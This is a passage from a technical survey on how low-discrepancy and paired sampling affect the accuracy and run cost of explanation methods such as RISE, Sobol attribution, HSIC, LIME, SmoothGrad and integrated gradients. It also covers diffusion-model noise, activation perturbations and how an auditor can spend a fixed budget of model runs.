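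Unscrambled points are slightly less efficient. The first point is 0 in every coordinate and the second is 1/2 in every coordinate, so the first two rows of A match those of B. Swapping a column between A and B leaves these rows unchanged, so 242 of the 3,936 runs repeat earlier ones.

Poor balance between cells does less harm here than in RISE, because each comparison changes one cell alone. In an additive model, the score of cell i depends only on its brightness a in A and b in B. If w is the cell's weight, the method averages

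½ w² (a − b)².

When a and b are uniform, main effects account for 2/7 of this expression's variance and the interaction between a and b for the other 5/7. If Sobol' points average the main effects exactly and do no better than MC on the interaction, they reduce the number of runs needed by a factor of 1.4. A larger reduction requires the two coordinates to be well balanced jointly, and 32 points achieve that for only some cells.

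With on/off masks, Sobol' points may do worse than independent points. In an additive model, a word's score is proportional to the number of masks in which A and B differ on whether the word is shown, which should be 16 of 32. Independent points give this count a typical error of 18%. Sobol' points give exactly 16 if the word's two coordinates have different first rows. If the first rows are the same, either A and B match in every mask and the word scores zero however important it is, or scrambling makes them differ in every mask and the score doubles. If the rows behave like random digits, they are the same for one word in 16, and the average variance is twice that of independent points.

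The case for evenly spread points is stronger when masks remove few words. At a threshold of 0.05, A and B disagree about a given word in only about 3 of 32 masks, and independent points would leave 4% of words untested. With Sobol' points, A and B each hide every word once or twice, so a word goes untested only if both hide it in the same masks. On BERT, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.05 improved the signed score from 0.598 to 0.527, slightly better than occlusion. But Fel and colleagues used the same sampler at both thresholds, so this comparison doesn't show whether even spacing helped. They attribute the poor result at 0.5 to masks that often removed critical words.

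### Separating the sampler from the rest

The Sobol method changes one cell at a time, which removes a source of noise unrelated to the choice of points. A cell that never affects the output therefore scores exactly zero with any sampler. Under RISE, the same cell's score has a typical error of 0.016 after 1,000 masks if the model's confidence is about 0.5 on every mask.

This may explain much of the difference Fel and colleagues found when they measured how quickly the two methods settle. They used 7×7 masks for both, explained EfficientNet's predictions on 500 images, and compared each map with the same method's map from 10,000 runs. The rank correlation after 1,000 and 7,000 runs was 0.8 and 0.97 for the Sobol method, and 0.65 and 0.73 for RISE.

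The test measures stability, since neither method's map serves as a reference for the other. RISE averages the model's confidence, while a total Sobol index measures squared changes, so a patch that lowers the confidence can have as high an index as one that raises it. Overlap between runs may have inflated the Sobol method's figures. If its shorter and longer runs both start at the beginning of the same sequence, the 10,000-run map reuses every mask from the 7,000-run map. Two averages of pure noise with that much overlap have a correlation of 0.84.

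Deletion scores depended more on the choice of index than on the choice between RISE and Sobol. When Fel and colleagues scored cells by their main effects alone, deletion on ResNet50V2 worsened from 0.121 to 0.170. They took this as evidence that interactions matter, but noise could produce the same result. In an additive model with 121 equally important cells, both indices of every cell equal 1/121, or about 0.008. With 32 independent points, noise alone makes the estimated main effects differ between cells by about 0.032 and the estimated total indices by only about 0.002, so the main-effect map would be nearly useless even without interactions.

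The number of runs depends most on the grid size. At N = 32, the method takes 1,632 runs on a 7×7 grid, 3,936 on an 11×11 grid, and about 1.6 million if every pixel of a 224×224 image is its own cell. Xplique's *Sobol Attribution Method*, the documentation for a library that includes the method, recommends grids from 7×7 to 11×11 and 16 to 64 points, and calls more points useless. It also recommends Sobol' points over the library's alternatives, Halton points and Latin hypercube samples, but gives no measurements for any of them.

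### Masks that measure dependence

Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, used on/off masks and a different score, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For each patch, HSIC measures how much the distribution of outputs differs between runs with the patch visible and runs with it hidden. Every run contributes to the score of every patch, so the number of runs does not grow with the number of patches. They used 764 or 1,536 runs on a 7×7 grid.

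The masks came from Latin hypercube sampling. To draw n masks, this method divides the range of each coordinate into n equal intervals, places one point in each interval, and matches the values across coordinates at random. When n is even, each patch is visible in exactly half of the on/off masks. Pairs of patches are balanced about as well as under independent sampling.

In a test on 100 images, with a reference of 13,000 runs for each method, HSIC converged much faster than RISE and the Sobol method. HSIC used Latin hypercube samples, which are less even than Sobol' points, so even spacing cannot explain its advantage over the Sobol method. A more likely reason is the statistic that each method computes from its runs.

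Novello and colleagues also reported scores for insertion, which starts from a blank image and adds pixels in order of importance, so a higher score is better. The scores below are for ResNet50 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.114 | 0.554 | 8.4 |
| Sobol | 0.121 | 0.370 | 5.3 |
| HSIC, 764 runs | 0.106 | 0.470 | 1.0 |
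| HSIC, 1,536 runs | 0.105 | 0.481 | 1.7 |

RISE beats the Sobol method on deletion here, the reverse of the earlier result. The Sobol method's deletion scores match the 2021 scores to three decimals for all four models, so Novello and colleagues may have copied them. The RISE scores changed by up to 0.015, which is larger than most of the gaps between the two methods in the original comparison.

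### Steadier scores and more faithful ones

Doubling the number of runs should roughly halve the variance of HSIC's scores, but it improved Deletion by only 0.001, with error bars of about 0.003. A sampler that needed half as many runs for the same accuracy would probably not produce a detectable improvement in Deletion either.

Deletion and insertion scores depend only on how a map ranks the pixels. Novello and colleagues suggest that deletion favours maps that pick out the key regions sharply, while insertion favours spread-out maps that bring in useful secondary regions early. RISE maps are more spread out than HSIC maps, which fits their results. A change in smoothing could therefore raise one score and lower the other even if the sampling error stayed the same.

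A map can also have no sampling error and still ignore the model. In the pointing game, always choosing the centre of the image succeeds on 69.6% of Pascal VOC pictures without any model runs. Fel's thesis reports that attribution maps were good enough to reveal biases in simpler cases but were of little use to real users in complex ones. Reducing the integration error makes a score more precise, but the score may still not help with the user's question.

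### Variants of LIME and RISE

LIME, another widely used method, hides each superpixel (a connected region of similar pixels) with probability 1/2 and fits an additive model to the outputs. With 200 superpixels, nearly every mask leaves between 80 and 120 visible, and a classifier may give almost the same low confidence to every masked image. The fitted coefficients are then small and nearly uniform.

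In *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) drew a separate visibility rate between 0 and 1 for each mask, so every number of visible superpixels was equally likely. They then reweighted the masks so that the regression still estimates LIME's original target. They tested this on 150 ImageNet pictures with 50 to 200 superpixels, using 1,000 masks and ten repeats. The outputs covered a wider range, the coefficients varied more between superpixels, and the additive model fitted better on average.

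None of these measures estimates sampling error, which the reweighting may increase. With 200 superpixels, it gives so little weight to masks that show many more or many fewer than half of them that 1,000 masks carry about as much information as 125 equally weighted ones. The regression has to fit 200 coefficients, so larger differences between coefficients and a closer fit could partly reflect noise. The visibility rates are also independent random draws, so spacing them evenly would be an easy addition, as it was for Shapley values.

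*Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) lists three RISE settings that users can change: the number of masks, the share of cells visible and the fineness of the grid. All three affect the map, so a fair test of a sampler has to hold them fixed. Sampling noise can also matter when other methods are compared with RISE. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* treats any advantage over RISE as evidence that an explanation method suits the model's architecture, but noise from the 4,000 random masks could produce part of that advantage.

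### Token masks in language models

Interpreto, an open-source library, offers the Sobol method for language models. Its documentation page, *Sobol Attribution*, lists words as the default unit, 32 perturbations, and a choice of Sobol', Halton or Latin hypercube points. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) states that attributions typically take 10 to 100 forward passes. By the N(d + 2) formula, 100 forward passes on a 20-word sentence allow only four points, too few to cover all eight ways to keep or mask even three words. The library's only faithfulness metrics for attributions are insertion and deletion.

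*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses the results so far to decide which parts of a language model's context to mask next, whereas low-discrepancy masks are fixed in advance. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) makes small changes to single tokens and compares the distributions of answers before and after. Estimating those distributions requires running the model repeatedly on the same input, and low-discrepancy masks can't reduce the randomness of the answers.

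Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, applied the total-index formula to parts of language models. They replaced a component's output with its output on another, similar prompt, using 500 matched pairs of prompts instead of points from a unit cube. In the small model GPT-2, the first layer's feed-forward block ranked first of 24 components for recalling facts by this index, but between ninth and thirteenth by standard importance scores. Its index was 2.3 times as large with this replacement as with its output set to zero. The choice of replacement can therefore change the exact score as well as its estimate. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* warns that average or zero values can feed a model artificial information, and it uses a dedicated mask token for hidden words.

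No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of low-discrepancy masks on explanations of text. The closest work uses low-discrepancy points to generate text. *QuasiMoTTo* (2026) chooses each token of an answer with one coordinate of a Sobol' point, so that the answers sampled in a group differ more from one another. In reinforcement learning, this reduced the share of groups that gave the model nothing to learn from.

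### The missing comparison

A simple test for images would keep the 7×7 grid, the dimming, the column swaps and the total index, and change only whether the 32 points are scrambled Sobol' or independent. Ten replicates of each on 100 images would take about 3.3 million runs. A reference map for each image, computed from a separate set of 1,024 independent points, would add 5.2 million. The whole experiment would take about four hours on one graphics processor at the speed Fel and colleagues report for ResNet50. The squared error against the reference would give the saving in runs directly, without a deletion or insertion score.

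## Experiments with noise on inputs and activations

Other explanation methods change the input continuously instead of hiding parts of it. Integrated gradients uses one random coordinate, the position along a path, while SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise to the input and can use hundreds of thousands.

### Even steps along a path

With a fixed baseline, integrated gradients averages a gradient over a single number, α. In a ReLU network, this gradient is a step function of α, because the path crosses from one linear piece to the next. Suppose it jumps once, by h, about halfway along. If we divide the path into 50 equal steps and take the gradient at the middle of each, the error is at most 0.01h. With 50 random values of α, the typical error is 0.07h, and reducing it to 0.01h would take 2,500 values. Smooth networks may need even fewer points. Gauss quadrature, with m suitably placed and weighted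 points, gives the exact average of any polynomial in α of degree up to 2m − 1.

Evenly spaced steps lose their advantage when the gradient fluctuates on a finer scale than the distance between steps. Smilkov and colleagues followed the gradient for one pixel along a path so short that the images at its two ends looked the same. The gradient changed sharply, even though the network classified every image correctly. If much of the full path is like this, a 50-step grid samples the fluctuations more or less at random, and the error from them falls only as 1/√n, where n is the number of steps. This may be one reason some users take hundreds of steps.

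### SmoothGrad in 150,528 dimensions

With the usual 50 or so samples, the typical error of each SmoothGrad score is 14% of the gradient's standard deviation under the noise. If that standard deviation is five times the score, the error is 70% of the score. Maps can look settled long before the scores for individual pixels are accurate. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) also judged by eye that the maps settle at around 50 to 70 samples, in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*.

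Using 64 scrambled Sobol' points instead would remove most of the error that comes from single coordinates, but some error from pairs of coordinates would remain. Only 32 different first rows are possible, so each is shared by 4,704 coordinates on average. As with patches that share a row, the sign of the noise in one of these coordinates determines its sign in the others. For about one pair in 32, the points therefore cannot average out an interaction that depends on the two signs.

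The error that is easiest to remove has little bearing on whether SmoothGrad is worth using. Suppose the class score is a quadratic function of the pixels, so that its gradient is linear in the noise. Averaging the gradients at one noisy image and its mirror image, which has the sign of all the noise reversed, then gives the exact SmoothGrad average. But this average is the ordinary gradient of the original image, which takes one run. SmoothGrad differs from the ordinary gradient only because of the even part of the gradient's response, which stays the same when the noise changes sign, and pairing does not help average that part.

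The Sobol' generator in PyTorch supports at most 21,201 dimensions, so a 224×224 colour image needs eight separate blocks of coordinates. If all the blocks use the same generator matrices, the program must also shuffle the order of the points within each block. Otherwise the first coordinate of every block follows the same pattern, apart from the scrambling.

Even the exact smoothed gradient may be a poor explanation. Zhou and colleagues applied SmoothGrad's usual noise to 1,000 ImageNet pictures and found that 12.6% of the noisy pixel values fell outside the range possible for real images. They proposed scaling each pixel's noise to its distance from the nearest limit. Fully black or white pixels then get no noise, which lowers the dimension somewhat but also changes the exact score.

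### Random baselines and inner noise

Some versions of integrated gradients average over many random baselines instead of fixing one. The integrand then depends on α and on the baseline x′, which can have as many coordinates as the image. Spacing α evenly removes only the variance that depends on α alone. If that variance is 20% of the total, even spacing reduces the number of runs needed by at most a factor of 1.25.

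How we divide the runs can matter more. With 1,000 gradient runs, we could use 20 baselines with 50 steps each, or 1,000 baselines with one value of α each. Let B be the variance of the exact scores across baselines, and let I be the variance from the interaction between α and the baseline. The variance is about B/20 for the first plan and about (B + I)/1,000 for the second, if the second plan's values of α are evenly spaced. The second plan is therefore better unless I is more than 49 times B. When the final score averages over baselines, computing an accurate integral for each one usually wastes runs.

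Bouhsine (2026), in *Bernstein-Schur Kernels*, found the same limit in a different problem. A kernel is a formula for how similar two data points are, and one factor of Bouhsine's kernel is 1/(r + ε), where r is the squared distance between the points and ε is a constant. Apart from a constant factor, this is the average of e^(−tr) over a random scale t. Each e^(−tr) is itself an average over random cosine waves, whose frequencies have as many coordinates as the data. Low-discrepancy values of t reduced the variance only by a constant factor, because most of the noise came from the average over cosine waves.

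Bouhsine's exact variance formulas show why the gain is small. When r equals ε, the scale t alone accounts for about 10% of the variance, and its share is hardly larger at other distances. Even perfectly spaced values of t can therefore reduce the number of draws by a factor of only about 1.1.

When Bouhsine computed the inner average exactly, a quadrature rule with 32 values of t was accurate to machine precision, while random values left an error of 0.054. With inner noise, a simple version of the rule was worse than random sampling, with an error of 0.38 compared with 0.17 for 32 draws. It used the same number of draws for every value of t, although some values had far more weight than others.

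### Smoothing functions that have no gradient

SmoothGrad's exact score is the gradient of a smoothed function, E(f(x + σz)), where z is standard Gaussian noise and σ is the noise level. The same gradient can be estimated from outputs alone, as the average of

f(x + σz) × z/σ.

In *Generalizing Stochastic Smoothing for Differentiation and Gradient Estimation*, Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues (2024) used estimators of this kind for functions with no useful gradient, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest path across a map. They compared samplers at about 1,024 samples and measured how far the estimated gradients were from the true ones.

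The best sampler divided the unit cube into a regular grid of smaller cubes and placed one random point in each. Latin hypercube samples came next, and plain MC was generally the worst. But the grid needs kⁿ samples for n inputs, where k is a whole number of at least 2. With k = 4, a list of five numbers takes 4⁵ = 1,024 samples, but a 12×12 map, which Petersen and colleagues used in another experiment, would take at least 2¹⁴⁴.

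They say the grid method's variance falls as 1/s^(1+2/n) for s samples and n inputs. They compare this with 1/√s for MC, but that is how fast MC's error falls, and its variance falls as 1/s. To match the grid method's variance, MC therefore needs about s^(2/n) times as many runs, ignoring constants. For 1,024 samples, this factor is about 100 with three inputs, 16 with five and 4 with ten, but only 1.1 with 144. The grid method's rate assumes a smooth function, and sorting has jumps, so the actual savings are probably smaller.

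Pairing did poorly in these tests. The estimator multiplies f by z, so averaging a pair cancels the even part of f, including any constant, and leaves the odd part unchanged. Petersen and colleagues got their best results by subtracting the average of the other samples from each output, which already removes most of the constant. Pairing then has little left to cancel, and it uses two runs for each independent draw. SmoothGrad uses the network's gradient directly, without multiplying by z, so the results for pairing do not apply to it.

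Like SmoothGrad, the experiments integrate a rough function over Gaussian or similar noise. But most of the functions had ten inputs or fewer, and they took so little computation that Petersen and colleagues could use up to 32,768 samples in some tests. A saving at 1,024 samples on a function of five numbers is therefore little evidence that the method would help with 50 noisy copies of a photograph.

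### Noise in diffusion models

Diffusion models come closer to explanation estimators in dimension and number of runs. They turn an array of Gaussian noise into an image by removing noise in steps. When these steps add no further randomness, the starting noise alone determines the image, so we can estimate the average of any property of the images by sampling that noise.

In *Antithetic Noise in Diffusion Models*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to choose the noise: independent draws, pairs (z and −z), and several replicates of a small Sobol' set. They used the same number of images for each method. They generated 3,200 images with a model trained on CIFAR-10, using 64 points in each Sobol' set. With two larger models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DiT, they generated 200 images per prompt or class, using only 8 points in each set. The table shows how many times more independent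 images would be needed for the same accuracy. The dimensions for the two larger models assume their usual image sizes.

| Model | Noise coordinates | Brightness, Sobol' | Brightness, pairs | Contrast, Sobol' | Contrast, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 32 | 33 | 23 | 22 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16,384 | 8.1 | 18.5 | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| DiT | 4,096 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 3.3 | 3.7 |

These savings are large for so few points in thousands of dimensions. Jia and colleagues take them as a hint that the effective dimension is much lower than the number of coordinates. That may be true in the superposition sense, but the results don't show that only a few coordinates matter.

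The success of pairing suggests that the output is close to a sum of separate effects, or at least to an odd function of the noise. For CIFAR-10 brightness, a 33-fold saving means the even part accounts for only about 1.5% of the variance. Jia and colleagues trace this near-odd symmetry to the denoising network. When they reversed the sign of its input, its output changed sign almost exactly, apart from a constant shift. The same symmetry probably explains much of the success of the Sobol' points, since they are almost paired in each coordinate.

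Sobol' sets of 8 points also have wide outermost intervals, which limit the variance reduction to a factor of about 18 for a linear function of Gaussian noise. Pairs average such a function exactly, which could explain why they did much better than Sobol' points for brightness in Stable Diffusion.

The gains were much smaller when another network computed the output. Jia and colleagues report small improvements for CLIP scores, which measure how well an image matches its prompt, and for MUSIQ, a network that rates image quality. They attribute this to the scoring networks being strongly nonlinear. In tests on methods that reconstruct damaged photographs of faces, pairs saved only a factor of 1.3 to 1.8 for two measures of reconstruction error. An explanation estimator is more like these cases than like average brightness, because it measures a classifier's response.

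Chen and Yu (2026), in *Diffusion Quasi-Monte Carlo*, ran two high-dimensional tests with scrambled Sobol' noise. The first used a model of handwritten digits with 784 noise coordinates and estimated the average pixel value. The estimate's standard deviation over 20 randomizations fell almost as fast as 1/n, compared with 1/√n for independent noise. This shows that a deep network and hundreds of inputs don't by themselves prevent a fast rate, although an average over all the pixels is about as favourable an output as one could choose.

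In the second test, a model reconstructed the swirling motion of a fluid from coarse, partial measurements. The noise had 40,960 coordinates, so Chen and Yu split it into two separately scrambled blocks. They used 256 samples for each of 20 cases and repeated the whole test 20 times. The last column assumes that the standard deviation under MC falls as 1/√n.

| Measure of accuracy | Fall in standard deviation | Approximate saving in runs |
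|---|---|---|
| Average absolute error | 47% to 66% | 3.6 to 8.7 |
| Structural similarity | 28% to 51% | 1.9 to 4.2 |
| Error in local curvature | none | none |

Generating the Sobol' noise added only 3% to the total time. The lack of any gain on the last measure, local curvature, suggests that gradient-based explanations may not benefit either. This is only indirect evidence, because local curvature depends on fine detail by comparing each point of the image with its neighbours, whereas SmoothGrad differentiates a network with respect to its input. Hok and Kucherenko's work on option prices is a closer parallel, and its savings were also usually much smaller for derivatives of the price than for the price itself.

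Chen and Yu also prove that the error falls at a rate of almost 1/n under conditions that include bounds on all derivatives of the network up to order s + 1, which is 785 for the digits. The constants can also depend on the dimension in an unspecified way, so the theorem gives no estimate of the saving at 256 samples.

### Choosing directions in activation space

Researchers can also add noise inside a network. To measure how much a layer's state matters for an answer, they can disturb the state many times, either with Gaussian noise or by substituting the layer's state from another prompt, and average the change in the output. Llama-3.1-8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers at every layer, so noise on one token has 4,096 coordinates and noise on a 100-token prompt has 409,600. None of the experiments above sampled a language model's activations, so the case for using low-discrepancy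 points there relies on analogy and calculation.

Noise on activations has one advantage over the noise in SmoothGrad. It is naturally stronger in some directions than in others, because the layer's states vary more in those directions. If the states have covariance matrix C, we can generate the noise as Az, where z is standard Gaussian and A is any matrix with AAᵀ = C. We have the same freedom to choose A when simulating price paths in finance.

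Principal components help more when the eigenvalues of C fall faster. The first ten of 4,096 components account for 94% of the noise variance if the j-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/j², but only 33% if it is proportional to 1/j.

However, a direction in which the state varies a great deal may have no effect on the answer, while a direction with little variance may decide it. We can instead look for the directions to which the output is most sensitive. A backward pass gives the gradient g of the output with respect to z. We draw some random noise, compute the matrix ggᵀ for each draw, and average these matrices. The eigenvectors of the average are the new directions, in order of their eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on. For Gaussian noise,

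variance not explained by the first k directions ≤ λ_(k+1) + λ_(k+2) + …

The bound also holds for ReLU networks, since it requires only first derivatives. If the output is linear in the state, a single direction accounts for all the variation in the output, and one backward pass finds it. Otherwise, m gradients can identify at most m directions, and small eigenvalues estimated from a few gradients are unreliable. Choosing the directions from separate runs keeps the final estimate unbiased.

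This works less well for SmoothGrad. Its integrand is already a gradient, so finding the sensitive directions would require second derivatives, which in a ReLU network are zero wherever they exist. SmoothGrad also estimates 150,528 scores from the same runs, and a rotation that helps with one pixel's score may not help with another's. By contrast, an experiment on activations often estimates only one number, such as the average change in a logit.

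### Even spacing in the leading directions only

Once the directions are in order, a hybrid scheme can use scrambled Sobol' points for the first k and independent random numbers for the rest. Let y stand for the first k inputs, and let g(y) be the average output when y is fixed and the other inputs vary. The variance of the estimate from n runs is then

V_k(n) + τ²/n.

The first term, V_k(n), is the variance of the RQMC estimate for g, a function of only k inputs. In the second term, τ² is the average variance left in the output when y is fixed. The two terms add because the remaining inputs are drawn independently of y and of one another.

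The second term falls at the Monte Carlo rate, so it limits how much low-discrepancy sampling can reduce the number of samples needed, as random orderings do for Shapley effects. If the leading directions explain a share R of the variance, that number can fall by at most a factor of 1/(1 − R).

| Share explained by the leading directions | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2 |
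| 80% | 5 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |

The actual saving will be smaller. Suppose that five directions explain 90% of the variance and that 64 Sobol' points reduce this part by a factor of 20. The remaining variance is then 0.9/20 + 0.1 = 0.145 of the Monte Carlo variance, a reduction by a factor of 6.9. Using more directions (a larger k) increases the share of variance they explain (R), but makes it harder to spread the points evenly. Some joint balance is guaranteed from 64 points for five coordinates, but only from 17 million for ten.

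We can estimate τ² directly by running the model twice with the same leading inputs and fresh values for the rest, then taking half the mean squared difference between the two outputs. For Bouhsine's kernel, this test would have shown that spacing t evenly could barely help.

The remaining directions could instead use Latin hypercube samples, which take no more runs than independent numbers and would also remove most of the error from those directions' main effects. Sobol' points could also be used in every direction, as Jia and colleagues did with up to 16,384 coordinates. The hybrid scheme avoids the software's limit on dimension and the shared rows that come with thousands of Sobol' coordinates. But if most of the variance outside the leading directions is additive, it misses a reduction in error that the other two schemes would provide.

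States taken from other prompts need a different method, because they form a finite list with no formula for turning uniform numbers into new states. Fitting a Gaussian distribution to the list would provide one, but could produce states that the network never reaches in normal use. A simpler approach is to sort the stored states along one sensitive direction, cut the list into n groups of equal size and draw one state at random from each. This keeps the original distribution and removes most of the variance explained by that direction alone. The remaining variance still contributes noise at the MC rate.

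## Spending a fixed number of model runs in an audit

An auditor usually has a limited number of model runs for checking how a model behaves. The auditor may want to explain one decision, such as a refused loan, or to estimate how strongly a feature affects the model's answers across thousands of prompts. A better sampler usually helps much more with the first task than with the second.

### How much a better sampler can save

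If low-discrepancy points average a share p of an estimator's variance exactly and do no better than MC on the rest, then to match them MC needs

1 / (1 − p)

times as many runs. A share of 70% gives a factor of 3.3. The table applies the formula to shares that Kang and colleagues measured on masked text and to the two mortgage integrands.

| Function and terms averaged exactly | Share of variance | Saving in runs |
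|---|---|---|
| Questions on a passage, 32–63 words, main effects | 29% | 1.4 |
| The same, main effects and pairs | 53% | 2.1 |
| Film reviews, 32–63 words, main effects | 68% | 3.1 |
| The same, main effects and pairs | 90% | 10 |
| Harder mortgage integrand, main effects | 94.1% | 17 |
| Easier mortgage integrand, main effects | 99.96% | 2,500 |

The text figures are for the model's average output. To get the same saving for one word's score, the masks must balance groups that are one word larger.

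The formula can err in either direction. Let a be the variance that remains in the easy part, relative to MC, and let b be the same ratio for the rest. The saving is then

1 / (p·a + (1 − p)·b).

If a is 0.001 instead of 0, the saving for the easier mortgage integrand drops from 2,500 to about 710, while a saving of 3.3 hardly changes. The value of b matters more for neural networks. Some balanced mask designs roughly double the error from triple interactions. With b = 2, a share of 90% gives a saving of 5 instead of 10. If the points also spread some of the harder terms evenly, b is below 1 and the saving is larger than the simple formula predicts. Owen writes that RQMC is seldom worse than MC overall.

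### More prompts or more perturbations

Now suppose the auditor wants a feature's average score over a large population of prompts. The auditor draws N prompts at random and makes n perturbed runs on each. Let B be the variance of the exact scores between prompts, and W the variance of a single run's result around its prompt's exact score. With independent perturbations, the average has

variance = B/N + W/(N·n).

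The table shows three ways to spend 10,000 runs when B = 1 and W = 4.

| Sampler | Prompts | Runs per prompt | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC | 1,000 | 10 | 0.0014 |
| Five times lower variance within each prompt | 1,000 | 10 | 0.00108 |
| MC | 10,000 | 1 | 0.0005 |

The better sampler reduces only the second term, which started at 0.0004. Using more prompts reduces the larger first term and leaves the second unchanged. Plain MC with one run per prompt therefore beats the better sampler by a factor of two. This plan works for random masks and SmoothGrad, where a single run gives an unbiased sample of the score. A Shapley value needs at least two runs per prompt, one with the feature and one without it.

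Low-discrepancy points can still help if the auditor spreads one set over all the prompts. Suppose a quarter of W comes from effects that a mask has equally on every prompt. With 8,192 prompts and one scrambled point for each, the points could remove nearly all of that quarter's contribution to the variance, which would fall from 0.00061 to 0.00049.

Reusing the same 10 masks for every prompt raises the variance for 1,000 prompts from 0.0014 to about 0.10, because the shared quarter of W then averages over 10 masks instead of 10,000 runs. A program that resets its random seed for each prompt reuses the masks in this way without any warning. The auditor should scramble the points afresh for each prompt.

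Prompts often have a cost of their own. Someone may have to write or label them, or the model may have to generate a long answer before the perturbed runs can start. If this setup costs as much as c runs, a budget of T runs pays for N = T/(c + n) prompts, and the variance becomes

(B + W/n)(c + n)/T = (Bc + W + Bn + Wc/n)/T.

Only the last two terms in the bracket depend on n. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

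n = √(cW/B).

With c = 16 and the same B, W and budget, the best n is 8 runs per prompt, which gives a variance of 0.0036. With either 1 or 64 runs per prompt, the variance is 0.0085. A sampler that cut the variance within each prompt fivefold would lower the 0.0036 to 0.0026, about the same reduction as using 1.4 times as many runs. The gain would be larger if the prompts were more alike. With B = 0.01, the best n is 80, and the same sampler would reduce the variance as much as tripling the number of runs.

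Two kinds of audit get the full fivefold saving in model runs: those that explain a single decision (N = 1) without generalizing to a wider population, and those that cover every prompt in a fixed test set, so that choosing prompts adds no sampling error.

A better sampler also helps when the auditor averages the absolute values of the scores. Suppose a feature has no effect on any prompt and W is still 4. With 10 runs per prompt, each estimate has a typical error of 0.63. If that error is Gaussian, the absolute values average 0.50 instead of zero, so the feature appears to matter, and adding prompts would not remove this bias. The false average is 1.6 with one run per prompt and 0.23 with the better sampler at 10 runs. For squared scores, the auditor can remove the bias by making two independent estimates for each prompt and averaging their products.

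### Run counts in recent work

Some recent attribution methods use more than 400 times as many model runs per input as others. The table shows how many inputs each method could explain with a million runs.

| Method | Runs per input | Inputs for a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| Upper end of the usual range in Interpreto | 100 | 10,000 |
| Random masks in the 2026 visual inspection audit | 4,000 | 250 |
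| SPEX, smallest setting | 16,128 | 62 |
| SPEX, largest setting | 43,008 | 23 |

Scoring a model's internal parts can take even more runs, because each setting of the parts must be tested on many questions. Butler and colleagues used 120 questions for attention heads, and testing 5,000 settings on that many questions would take 600,000 model runs.

The time a run takes varies just as widely. A language model's forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. For a model with eight billion parameters and prompts of 500 tokens, 10,000 runs take 8 × 10¹⁶ operations, or about seven minutes on a processor that sustains 200 trillion operations per second, so an auditor may gain little by saving runs. Image generation is slower, and Jia and colleagues needed about five minutes to generate 100 images for one prompt with Stable Diffusion. At that rate, 200 prompts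 with 200 images each take about 33 hours. The 4.5-fold saving that Sobol' points achieved for contrast would reduce this to about seven and a half hours.

### A pilot before the main runs

To measure the saving in advance, the auditor can start from Owen's defaults: scrambled Sobol' points with Joe and Kuo's constants, a power-of-two sample size and ten replicates. A pilot for an explanation estimator could go as follows:

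1. Pick a few typical prompts or images, and a sample size n that the main audit could afford, such as 64.
2. For each, compute the score from ten independently scrambled sets of n points.
3. Divide the variance of the ten scores by 10. This estimates the variance of their average.
4. Compute the variance that the current sampler would have with 10n runs, and divide it by the result of step 3.

If the current sampler is plain MC and the score is a simple average, step 4 needs no new runs. Each scrambled point is individually uniform, so the sample variance of all 640 values is a good estimate of σ², and dividing it by 640 gives the MC variance. For a regression such as KernelSHAP, the auditor should run ten batches of the current sampler with the same number of model runs. If generating the points takes noticeable time, Owen suggests comparing the two methods at equal elapsed time instead.

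Paired sampling has an even simpler test, which is the correlation ρ between the two outputs in a pair. Jia and colleagues show that pairing multiplies the variance by 1 + ρ, so a correlation of −0.8 cuts the variance by a factor of five, and a positive correlation increases it.

Ten replicates give only a rough estimate of the saving. If their errors are Gaussian, a measured fivefold saving is compatible with a true factor from 1.5 to 10.6. Pooling the variances from ten prompts narrows this range to 3.6 to 6.6, if the prompts are about equally noisy. Testing several prompts is sensible anyway, because the saving may differ between them.

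The auditor also has to divide the main budget between the number of replicates, R, and the number of points in each, n. If the variance of one replicate falls as n^(−a), the variance of the average at a fixed budget is proportional to R^(a−1). Doubling the number of replicates then quadruples the variance if a is 3, raises it by 41% if a is 1.5, and leaves it unchanged if a is 1, the MC rate. Extra replicates therefore add little variance when low-discrepancy points barely improve on MC.

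Jia and colleagues tried several ways of dividing 3,200 images into replicates. For brightness and average pixel value, 50 replicates of 64 points gave the shortest intervals, while larger sets worked better for contrast and the vertical centre of brightness. For the MUSIQ quality score, which is the most similar of these to an explanation estimator, the choice made little difference, though the division with the most replicates did best.

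Auditors who don't know how many runs they need can use a stopping rule. Sorokin (2025), in *Algorithms and Scientific Software for Quasi-Monte Carlo, Fast Gaussian Process Regression*, describes one that starts with about 15 replicates, computes a confidence interval widened by a safety factor, and doubles n until the interval is narrow enough. Sobol' points suit this rule because each doubling keeps all the earlier runs.

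### Confidence intervals from a few replicates

The standard 95% interval for the exact score is

average ± t × S/√R,

where S is the standard deviation of the R replicates and t comes from Student's t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in S. The interval extends 0.72 S either side of the average with ten replicates and 1.24 S with five. It is exact if the replicates are Gaussian, and it becomes accurate for other distributions as R grows. But accuracy usually favours a small R, and *Error estimation for quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) notes that existing theory gives only a limited understanding of how well such intervals work.

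*Confidence Intervals for Randomized Quasi-Monte Carlo Estimators* (L'Ecuyer, Nakayama and colleagues, 2023) tests three methods of building these intervals on six functions with known averages. Each function was combined with five kinds of RQMC points, four dimensions from 4 to 32, five sample sizes from 64 to 16,384, and 5, 10, 20 or 30 replicates, which makes 2,400 cases. Each method produced 1,000 intervals per case and failed that case if fewer than 927 contained the true average.

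| Method | Failures in 2,400 cases |
|---|---|
| Student's t | 3 |
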